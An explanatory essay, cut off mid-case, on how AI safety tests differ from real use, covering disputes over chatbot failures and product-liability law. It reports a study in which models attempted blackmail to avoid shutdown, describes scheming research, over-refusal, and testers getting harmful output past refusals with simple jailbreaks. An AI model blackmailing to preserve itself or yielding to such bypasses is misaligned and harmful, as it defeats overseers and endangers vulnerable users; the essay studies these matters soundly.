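# Whose inputs count when judging whether an AI system is unsafe

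## What is in dispute when someone says a safety test is not how people use the product?

To test the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a tester sends it questions or instructions and counts how many of its responses are harmful. Developers run such tests before they release a chatbot or a coding assistant, and outside academics and government institutes run them too. When a system does badly, its maker often replies that real people do not use the product that way. The tester answers that some will, and both can be right. The maker's reply is a claim about how often certain inputs occur, and a tester who made up the inputs has not measured that.

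Software engineers had a version of this argument long before chatbots. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished "debug testing", in which the tester looks for failures in order to fix them, from "operational testing", in which inputs arrive in the same proportions as in real use and the tester waits for failures to occur. According to them, debug testing gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the repaired program is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describe similar aims for testing large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Evaluators want to stress-test a model in situations that will hardly ever arise, and also to know how often it will misbehave after release. They write that many current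 evaluations draw their prompts from a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs. Such prompts are useful for finding failures, but it is a mistake to read the results as an estimate of how often the model will fail after release.

### The parts of a test

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine red teaming, which is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. In a typical test, the tester sends a text prompt, the system responds, and a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as harmful. The test produces a rate, the fraction of responses judged harmful. They treat this rate as an estimate and argue that the quantity being estimated has to be defined by stating the distribution of harmful requests, the conditions for the attacker and what counts as success. Many published rates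 come without one or more of these.

The judge also introduces errors. In one worked case, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Its errors are mostly false alarms for one system and mostly missed failures for the other, so it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%.

A harm rate is the share of responses, conversations or users for which the judge finds the output harmful, and the choice of unit matters a good deal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from the documentation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Out of 328 test prompts, four led to a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, or about 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Without that number, readers can't calculate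 the harm rate per response, which is the relevant rate for users because they receive responses.

### Two distributions and three kinds of user

An input distribution describes which inputs a system receives and how often each kind occurs. The deployment distribution, P, covers the inputs a released system gets from all its users, including hostile ones. The test distribution, Q, covers the inputs an evaluator chose for a test. "That is not how people use it" means that Q differs from P, which is nearly always true and often intentional. Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, advises that a standard test set should mirror the product's traffic, while an adversarial one should contain inputs that could draw out problematic output.

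An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes or selects because it is likely to make the system fail. It may not look like an attack, and the person typing it may mean no harm. Google calls a question "implicitly adversarial" if it seems innocuous but touches on health, finance or religion, and many ordinary people ask such questions. A jailbreak is a kind of adversarial prompt meant to get a model to give what its developer trained it to refuse.

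MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), has measured the effect of jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 264 prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, first in plain form and then as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Changing Q thus raised the rate by about two thirds, even though the systems stayed the same. Neither figure is a harm rate under P, because all 264 prompts concerned hazards and most chatbot conversations do not.

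The people behind the inputs fall roughly into three groups. Ordinary users have everyday aims, vulnerable users would be harmed more than most by a given answer, and hostile users want the harmful output. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) built its test around similar figures, which it called typical, vulnerable and malicious. It warned that these terms are contested, that few people fit only one of them, and that a prompt does not always reveal its writer's intent. The next version, *AILuminate* (2025), instead divided its imagined users into "naive" and "knowledgeable", defined both as malicious or vulnerable people seeking hazardous responses, and left out the typical adult. A maker who objects that such a benchmark does not describe the average customer is correct, but it was not designed to do so.

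### One invented day of conversations

People use a single test result to answer three different questions: whether a system can produce a harmful output at all, how often it does so in use, and how many people are hurt. The answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and a failure is a conversation containing a harmful output.

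| Users | Conversations a day | Failure rate per conversation | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) | about 10 |
| Vulnerable | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 9 |
| Hostile | 1,000 | 1 in 10 (10%) | 100 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 8,400 (0.012%) | about 119 |

Three parties can report different failure rates for the same system on the same day and all be right. A tester who imitates hostile users reports 10%, which measures how well the safeguards hold against somebody determined to get the harmful output. The maker samples ordinary conversations and reports 0.001%, which is the risk in an ordinary person's conversation. An auditor with access to all the traffic reports 0.012%, which is the share of all conversations that go wrong.

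"Hardly anyone does that" can be true of the inputs that produce most of the failures, so it is a poor guide to where failures occur. Hostile users here account for one conversation in a thousand but about 84% of the failures. If the maker eliminated every failure among ordinary users, the daily total would fall only from 119 to 109.

The overall rate also depends heavily on the number of hostile conversations, which outsiders cannot see. If there were 100 a day instead of 1,000, and total traffic stayed the same, failures would drop to about 29 a day; with 10,000, they would rise to about 1,020. Only the maker has the logs, and even the maker must guess at users' intent. Auditing the conversations is also hard, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, against 119 real failures.

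The dispute may be over whether the system can produce a harmful output at all. In that case, one reproduced failure settles it, whoever typed the input. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" that is valuable even without a failure rate. A test that finds no harmful output is weak evidence that the system can't produce one. As Kaur points out, a test will probably miss an output that the system produces only rarely, so such a system is nearly as likely to pass as one that never produces it.

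**How often does it happen in use?** Here the tester needs P, or at least a rough idea of it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real conversations:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

One illustration uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm had a prevalence of 0.05% and hate and toxicity 0.14%. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence gives about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate and toxicity failures per 100,000 queries. Hate and toxicity failures are therefore about six times as common as self-harm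 failures in estimated use, compared with roughly twice as common on the benchmark. The calculation assumes that real queries in a category fail as often as the benchmark's prompts do, which a maker is likely to dispute.

**How many people does it hurt?** A failure rate alone is not enough to tell. The v0.5 paper separates a hazard, which is a source or situation with a potential for harm, from the harm itself, and a judge reading outputs sees only hazards. In the invented example, the 100 hostile failures might all come from one persistent person who does nothing with the answers, or one of them might help somebody injure many others. The relevant measure there is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The nine failures among vulnerable users could do more harm than the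 other 110 combined.

A trial benchmark by Yu and colleagues, on the mental health of American teenagers, partly accounts for how many people use each model. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each fell short of a "Good" response in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, largely because the estimate assigns ChatGPT a far greater share of teenage users. Yu and colleagues note that the figure does not estimate how many teenagers came to harm. It combines survey data with assumptions about how often teenagers ask, and is better suited to setting priorities.

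### Why a result on Q sets no limit on harm under P

Let h(x) be the chance that the system responds harmfully to input x. The harm rate in the test is the average of h weighted by Q, and the harm rate in use is the average of the same h weighted by P:

- harm rate under Q = Σ Q(x) h(x)
- harm rate under P = Σ P(x) h(x)

Kaur gives the argument in its simplest form. Suppose every failure lies in some region A of the possible inputs. The distribution of test inputs, Q, can give A almost no weight while the distribution of inputs in actual use, P, gives it nearly all. The system then passes the test almost every time but fails almost everyone after release.

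Suppose a system behaves well at first but fails in every conversation that runs past thirty turns, and a fifth of real conversations get that far. A test made of single messages will show a harm rate of zero, while the rate in real use is 20% of conversations. Testing ten times as many single messages will show zero again, because a larger sample only reduces uncertainty about the kinds of input the test includes. Such tests are common. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges.

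The maker can use the same reasoning. If the failures occur on inputs that are common in Q and rare in P, a system can fail most of a test and harm very few people. Neither side can infer the harm rate under P from the rate under Q without an assumption that links the two. One such assumption is that no input is more than w times as common in P as in Q. The harm rate under P is then at most w times the rate under Q, because each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most w. If some real input never appears in the test, no finite w exists and the guarantee no longer holds. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes similar results in learning theory, which bound a model's error in a new setting by its error in the old one plus terms for how far the two settings differ.

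Another link is weighting each group's failure rate by its share of use, as in the invented example. This works if the prompts a tester writes on behalf of a group, such as vulnerable users, fail about as often as the prompts those users actually type. Small differences in wording put that in doubt, because one prompt's result is a poor guide even to the results of its own paraphrases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generated 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that a rewrite could shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude without changing the meaning.

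A fixed Q can also miss changes to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of models further trained to sound warm or empathetic. They became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Kaur also measured a gap between well-known test prompts and ordinary conversations, but that comparison does not show how close the prompts are to real attacks.

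### Testing too narrowly, and testing for uses that hardly occur

An evaluator can go wrong by leaving out inputs that people do send. Users then meet the failure before anyone has looked for it, and the maker must repair a product already in use. Williams and colleagues report a case from OpenAI's own releases, in which GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They found afterwards that an audit of responses to ordinary past conversations would have caught this modest failure before release, whereas a list of known dangers would not have included it.

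The opposite error is to fill a test with inputs that almost nobody sends. Frankl and colleagues used simple mathematical models to show that a method which is better at finding failures can leave a program less reliable, because the effort goes into defects that have little effect in operation. AI systems have a further problem, over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model trained to pass a test full of alarming prompts may refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses. Maple and colleagues note that a system which does nothing is "vacuously safe". Three of the eight systems they tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the plain prompts, and one explanation they consider is that those systems refused anything written like a jailbreak, whatever its content. The v0.5 benchmark included harmless prompts that could have exposed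 over-refusal, but its makers lacked the resources to score them for it.

The weight the second error deserves depends on what is at stake. Frankl and colleagues state that they measured a defect's importance only by how often it causes failure, not by how bad the failure is. That is a fair simplification for a spelling checker, but it leaves out most of the problem for a model that might help someone build a weapon, since a use that occurs once in a million conversations may be the one worth testing for. Kaur expresses the trade-off as the harm of releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm of delaying a safe one. A regulator who sets this ratio at 100, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe, needs enough evidence to lower those odds to 1 to 100 before approving release. A maker who sets it at 2 only needs to lower them to 1 to 2, so the regulator and the maker may disagree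 about the release even if they accept every number in the test.

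## What do companies and testers say when a failed test is disputed?

Companies that dispute a failed safety test usually raise one of four objections: the tester put in more effort than a real user would, the failure is too rare to matter, the tester posed as a person who does not exist, or the tester broke the product's rules. Each is at least partly a claim of fact, so evidence could support or refute it. Often only the company has that evidence, though in some disputes the tester has left out a number that readers need.

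### Meta's claim that the failure was too rare

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on its test of Meta's chatbots on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Over several months, its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 and held hundreds of conversations that escalated to sexual topics, to check whether the safeguards worked. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports that the chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conversations with users who had identified themselves as minors. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*, the chatbots sometimes steered toward explicit talk themselves.

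A Meta spokesperson called the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days. In the same statement, quoted in Information Age's *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*, the spokesperson promised extra measures against people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Meta was therefore objecting both that such responses took effort to produce and that they were rare. Meta also stopped its main chatbot from engaging in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Instagram later blocked such accounts from its platform for user-made chatbots, which 404 Media found by trying to log in (*Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*).

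A rate of 0.02% is one response in 5,000. If Meta's figure is right, sexual content for minors was uncommon but not hypothetical, because Meta had counted it in real use. Some of it may have been much milder than what the Journal's testers received.

The figure is also hard to interpret because its denominator is every response to a user under 18, including homework help and answers about football. Suppose one response in 1,000 came during romantic role-play, and a fifth of those were sexual. The overall rate would be 0.02%, but the rate within romantic role-play would be 20%. The Journal was testing something close to the second rate, so its result and Meta's could both be accurate.

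A rate per response also doesn't show how many teenagers were affected. Suppose a million teenagers each receive 200 responses in a month. At 0.02%, 40,000 of those 200 million responses would be sexual. If no teenager received more than one, 40,000 teenagers, or 4%, would receive sexual content. If the sexual responses all came in long role-plays, with 50 going to each teenager involved, only 800 would. The second case affects far fewer teenagers but probably harms each of them more.

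Meta's figure could have two further gaps, depending on how the company counted. If it used the birth date on the account, the figure excludes children who signed up as adults. The figure also depends on which responses Meta counted as sexual. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes an internal Meta document that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but not descriptions of sexual actions in role-play. Meta responded that the document conflicted with its broader policies and that it had changed the standards. A count based on standards like those in the document would miss many responses that parents would object to.

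The 0.02% figure still matters because it is the only number in the dispute that comes from the deployment distribution, P. Journalists could not have produced it by staging conversations, however many they staged. If it is roughly right, the great majority of what these chatbots wrote to teenagers was not sexual, and someone who read only the Journal's transcripts might have guessed otherwise. To make its objection a good one, Meta would need to report how many teenagers were affected and how severe the content they received was, and let an outsider check a sample of the conversations.

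Meta has apparently used the same kind of test on its competitors. Citing WIRED, The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* describes a project in which hundreds of contractors created accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18, then sent rival chatbots prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. One round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. This suggests that Meta thought it was useful to know how a chatbot answers an invented child, though it doesn't show that the Journal's conversations were typical.

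### The New York Times suit and the chat logs

A copyright case shows what can happen when a company has to share its usage data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reproducing passages of its articles almost word for word. In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, OpenAI said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. It said the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and prompts that violated its terms of use, and added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

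The Times called the hacking charge "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles. As with other existence proofs, the number of attempts doesn't affect whether the model could reproduce the articles. It does affect any estimate of how often that happens, but "tens of thousands of attempts" is ambiguous. It could mean trying thousands of different articles a few times each, which would be a survey of what the model had memorized, or trying the same 100 articles hundreds of times each, which would mean that the examples were rare flukes.

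The publishers asked for a sample of users' ChatGPT conversations, partly to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their work and partly to rebut the claim that they had manufactured the examples. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy and that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The suit is still pending.

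A sample that large can test a claim of rarity well. A use that occurs in one conversation in a million should appear about 20 times among 20 million. OpenAI's 99.99% figure, read literally, leaves 2,000 conversations that might be relevant. Few testers will ever get such access, and the loss of privacy that OpenAI described is real, since the people in the logs did not agree to have their conversations used as evidence. But the order shows that when a company tells a tester "hardly anyone does that," people outside the company can sometimes check the claim against its logs.

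### Was the person in the test too artificial?

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems flag a high-risk conversation, such as one about suicide or an eating disorder. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, tested these alerts in two ways. The Youth AI Safety Institute's published assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), describes both.

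In one test, the group opened more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived.

The other test used a standard set of mental-health prompts over several weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from the linked account of a supposed 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. Two alerts came, one three hours and one three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts came again, both within an hour of testing on the relevant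 topics.

It would be fairer to compare the two alerts with the number of distinct crises than with the 251 prompts, which gives a misleading success rate of under 1%. A parent needs to hear about a crisis, but does not need 251 separate messages about it. The assessment's criticism that neither alert was repeated as the conversations continued is more reasonable.

OpenAI objected to the timing of Common Sense Media's tests. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes a company statement that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded before activation" of the parental controls was complete. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), a spokesperson told NPR that account linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that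 some had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several of the accounts linked for longer had still produced no alerts.

The timing objection is valid for accounts tested less than three hours after being linked. The lack of alerts on those accounts shows an activation delay, but it is weak evidence about whether the alerts work afterward. The objection does not apply to the other accounts. The assessment does not report the two groups separately, so readers cannot tell how much of the result still holds. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier would settle the question with little effort.

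However, even the newest accounts match a situation a real family could be in. A parent may well link the accounts because something already seems wrong, and the teenager may talk to the chatbot about it that evening. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the assessment, so a parent who read them earlier would not have known to wait.

The testers also think that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one disclosure, a conclusion their data support less well. The accounts that produced no alerts were free as well as new, while the account that produced the two later alerts was paid. One of those alerts followed a conversation on August 28, three days after the second round of testing began, which left little time to build up a history unless the account was already in use. Account type, time since linking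 and history could each explain the difference.

Other findings do not depend on linking, so OpenAI's timing objection does not affect them. For 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterward, while the share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The testers caution that a change in the underlying model between the two rounds could explain these shifts. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates.

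Anthropic, as the tester, has faced a similar objection. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers into invented workplaces as agents with access to company email. In the best-known scenario, the model discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

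Critics called this contrived because the scenario supplied both a threat and a means of blackmail, and left the model little else to try. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticized such research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers do not share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their animals, and the institute's researchers warned that work on AI could repeat these mistakes. They asked for clearer theory and better controls.

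Lynch and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that they had deliberately limited the model's options, that the scenarios placed an unnatural amount of important information close together, and that they knew of no such behavior in real deployments. They argued that a stress test should find dangerous behavior before companies give models that much access and autonomy. This is a sound reason to run the test, but the 96% figure does not predict how often office agents will blackmail anyone, and they did not present it as a prediction.

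They also ran a version in which the model first considered whether its situation was real. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the model's stated belief may have depended on how it was going to act. A better check would give the model an acceptable alternative to blackmail, or separate the threat from the compromising email, and change nothing else.

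The same approach works for the alert dispute. "That person does not exist" is a good objection when the company can name the unrealistic feature and the failure goes away once the tester removes it. If the failure persists after such changes, the invented name and backstory matter much less. Simulated users can still differ from real ones in ways that testers haven't thought to vary.

### How much effort is too much?

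The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group that previously published as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, released a test of ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. Its researchers posed as children and judged 41% of the responses harmful. The share rose to 82% when they used simple techniques to get past refusals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the harmful responses included ways to self-harm and a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. The group also said that OpenAI's promised parental alerts almost never arrived, though this result, too, may depend on how long the accounts had been linked.

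Newsroom America's story, which relies on the group's announcement, contains no reply from OpenAI. The group anticipated the objection that the children in its tests were simulated. It said that real children are still in danger and that the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail "even once".

By that standard, the percentages hardly matter, since one harmful response would be enough. Under a less absolute standard, the two numbers are open to different objections. The objection that testers tried too hard to get harmful responses can apply only to the rise from 41% to 82%, because they got the 41% without the bypasses. The remaining objection to the 41% is that such responses may be rare in ordinary use, since the group chose the prompts and most children's conversations with ChatGPT are presumably about other things.

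In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test the previous year, researchers invented three 13-year-olds, wrote 20 prompts for each, and collected 1,200 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. They classified 638 of the responses (53%) as harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The fall to 41% in 2026 is evidence of improvement only if the prompts and the judging were comparable. The group's page, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, reports that in the simulated conversations ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within two minutes and produced a suicide plan within 65.

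Global News reported that when ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by offering an innocent reason for the request. That takes no technical skill, and a teenager might do it without thinking of it as an attack. In the reply that appears in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, OpenAI said its work on refining the chatbot's responses was ongoing and did not dismiss the 2025 test as unrealistic.

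Testers can also answer a complaint about effort by giving several products the same prompts. In March 2026 the group and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten chatbots, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds to ask for help with violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten assisted, across more than 700 responses, and that two, Perplexity and Meta AI, did so almost every time. If some products pass, a company whose product fails cannot easily call the test impossible. The comparison does not show that the prompts are common, and a product may pass by refusing too much.

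The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, imitated a more determined user. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it had identified from usage statistics as the most used platforms. It randomly assigned each platform either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. In *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, GAO reported that all four produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or by suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

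Company officials generally told GAO that they would continue to improve safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a blog's account of the findings. Meta had answered the Journal differently. The companies would have had trouble arguing that 12 hours is too long, since a person planning a mass killing can be expected to spend a day on it.

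A stronger reply would have been that the plans added little to what an attacker could already find. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours, while the work would otherwise take weeks or months. Having a group of people plan the same attacks without a chatbot would test that claim directly. Each platform was tested on only one scenario, so the results show that the failure can happen on all four, but not which is safest or how often an attempt succeeds.

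So the same number of hours can be excessive in one test and modest in another, depending on what the imagined user wants. A company that objects to the effort should be able to show how much time and how many attempts real users with that aim typically spend, and that the system stays safe within those limits. Meta offered no such evidence when it complained about people who "spend hours". Its complaint is also weaker for a companion chatbot than it would be for a search engine, because companions are partly meant for long conversations. The tester has to report every attempt, including the ones that failed.

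### When the tester breaks the rules

OpenAI's complaint that the Times had violated its terms of use is partly an argument about blame. OpenAI made a similar argument in the Raine case, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if a user's breach reduces a company's legal responsibility, it doesn't show that the failure is rare. A rule makes a failure rarer only to the extent that it changes what people do.

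Age rules are a useful example because there is some evidence on how well they work. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that sign-up does not verify this permission, and that its testers never had to prove the ages they entered. Parents often do not know that their teenagers use chatbots. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), given to a US Senate committee on behalf of Common Sense Media, states that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, while only 37% of their parents knew.

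OpenAI also tries to detect minors who have registered as adults. To test this, the Institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts covered subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and the testers eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its answers, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. A week is a short trial for a system meant to learn from patterns of use, and OpenAI may catch other children sooner. Even so, a company in this position cannot assume that children don't use its adult product just because the terms forbid it.

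Rules against hostile use have a different weakness, since the people they target already intend to break them. In the GAO test, suspending an account enforced the rules but did not stop the investigators from getting a plan. A suspension is much more useful if it keeps an attacker out for months than if the attacker can return within a minute using a new email address. To support this fourth objection, a company would have to show how quickly it detects breaches, how many of the people it removes come back, and how much its enforcement reduces harmful use.

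## How does product safety law decide which uses a maker must allow for?

Courts usually require a maker to allow for a use it could have predicted, even if the instructions forbid it. In such cases they reject the defense that nobody was supposed to use the product that way, which makers of cars, cologne and lighters have all raised. But makers do not have to plan for everything a person might do, and courts have differed on where the limit is.

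### The range of uses

Committees that write safety standards work from a common guide, *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, from the international standards organizations ISO and IEC. The guide defines intended use as use that follows the information provided with a product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behavior of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. ISO/IEC acknowledge that many suppliers may feel their customers do not use a product as intended, but still tell designers to consider known human behavior.

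Standards writers also recognize "other expected use", which *Guidance use conditions in standards* describes as use that goes beyond what the manufacturer's information covers but is not misuse. At the far end is what one medical-device standard calls "abnormal use". The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists the standard's examples, which are gross negligence, sabotage and intentional disregard of safety information. A chair can illustrate the whole range:

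| Kind of use | Example | Must the maker plan for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Sitting on the chair | Yes |
| Other expected use | Carrying or cleaning it | Yes |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Standing on it to reach a shelf | Yes |
| Abnormal use | Sawing partway through a leg as a prank | Generally not |

Most disputes concern the boundary between the last two rows. Whether the user acted on purpose does not settle them, because reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's entry for the term. The Johner Institute classes a hospital technician's disabling of a respirator's distracting alarms as abnormal use. An engineer who knew that the alarms went off constantly might call the same act predictable.

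### What European law requires

The European Union has one law on which consumer products companies may sell and another on who pays when a product injures someone. The first is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023). It has applied since December 13, 2024, according to *Regulation 2023/988/EU* (2023), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Under this regulation, a product is safe if, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity.

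Anyone assessing a product under the regulation must consider who uses it, especially the risk to vulnerable consumers. The assessor must also consider whether the product's appearance will lead people to use it in ways its designer did not intend. For example, a small child may bite a candle that looks like a cupcake. Products that children are likely to use need the same attention even if nobody designed them for children. For some products, the assessment must also cover malicious third parties, such as a hacker who could make an internet-connected heater overheat.

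The second law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) notes that member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use".

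The European Commission's original proposal, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to reasonably foreseeable "use and misuse". The corresponding article in the adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* mentions only use. However, the directive's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances" in foreseeable use. Their examples are a machine operator's lapse in concentration and the behaviour of children.

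Another recital refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which suggests that a maker need not allow for deliberate criminal use, even when it is predictable. But a security weakness can itself be a defect, and under the directive a third party's act, even a criminal one, does not reduce the maker's liability if the defect also caused the damage. The owner of the connected heater was using it lawfully when the hacker interfered, so the maker could still be liable for a fire.

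### Crashing a car and scenting a candle

American courts argued over "intended use" in a series of cases about car crashes. In February 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair. The impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The mechanism's solid shaft ran from a few inches ahead of the front tires to a point directly in front of the driver. Larsen argued only that this design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

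In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), General Motors argued that it made cars for driving, not colliding, so it had no duty to make them safer in a collision, even if it could foresee collisions. The trial court agreed, but a federal appeals court did not. Judge Gibson called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". People cannot drive on public roads without some risk of a crash, and Gibson cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are eventually involved in an accident that injures or kills someone.

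The court required General Motors to take reasonable care to limit the injuries that a crash causes, but not to build an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water". The company would have to pay only for the additional harm the design caused. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair's steering was defective.

Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Evans v. General Motors*, and for some years judges had to choose between the two rulings. An appeals court opinion on Justia, a legal website, describes "two fairly definite lines of conflicting authority". The court that decided *Evans* abandoned its position in 1977.

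Car crashes were so common that General Motors could hardly deny foreseeing them. *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), decided by the Maryland Court of Appeals, involved a much rarer kind of accident. In June 1969, Nancy Moran, aged 17, and her friend Randy Williams, 15, were in a basement with a lit candle that they agreed had no scent. Williams said "Well, let's make it scented" and poured Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto it, below the flame. The cologne ignited and burned Moran's neck and breasts.

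Tigress was about 82% alcohol, and its vapor could ignite at 73°F (23°C), roughly room temperature. Company officials knew it was flammable, but the bottle carried no warning. Fabergé argued that it could not have foreseen anyone using cologne this way, and the product had a 27-year history without accidents. A jury awarded Moran $27,000 and her father about $2,700 for medical expenses, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

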